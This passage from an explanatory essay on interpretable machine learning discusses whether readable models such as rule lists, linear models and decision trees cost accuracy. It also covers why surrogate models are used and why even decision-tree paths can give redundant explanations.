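Whether a readable model is practical depends on how much accuracy is lost by using it. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. In predicting new arrests, a machine-learned list of three rules based on age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Needing more information also creates more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in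 New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

More recent results suggest that the accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies with the task. In Eshbaugh's 2025 experiments, a linear model trained directly on the data was somewhat less accurate than a neural network at predicting medical costs, but far less accurate at predicting the strength of concrete. This is evidence against replacing every network with a linear model, but it isn't a fair test of Rudin's advice. That advice also covers rule lists and additive curves, and Rudin expects people to improve the features as they learn from the model.

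Readable language models are still far less capable than ordinary ones. OpenAI found in 2025 that its weight-sparse transformers, the closest thing to a readable language model, become easier to interpret but less capable as they get sparser. Larger models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI's researchers think the cost will probably keep anyone from training the most capable models this way. Anyone who wants to understand a capable language model therefore has to study one that is hard to read.

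A readable replacement also can't explain decisions that a network has already made. If a bank's network rejected an applicant last year, the applicant needs an explanation of that network, even if the bank has since replaced it with a list of rules.

A surrogate that is accurate enough can be used in place of the network. For example, Wood-Doughty and colleagues fitted linear models to a network's predictions. These models predicted the true medical codes better overall than models trained on the codes themselves, though not for the top-ranked codes. Once a hospital uses such a model to make its predictions, only the model's accuracy matters, and it no longer needs to match the network.

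A readable form also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that even decision trees can give arbitrarily redundant explanations. Suppose a tree tests whether a patient is over 50, then checks cholesterol on both branches, and predicts high risk whenever cholesterol is high. For a 60-year-old with high cholesterol, the path through the tree is "over 50 and high cholesterol", which suggests that age mattered, even though high cholesterol alone would have given the same prediction. Marques-Silva recommends computing a set of features that guarantees the output and contains nothing unnecessary. For a decision tree, an algorithm can do this efficiently, and the resulting explanation is exact.
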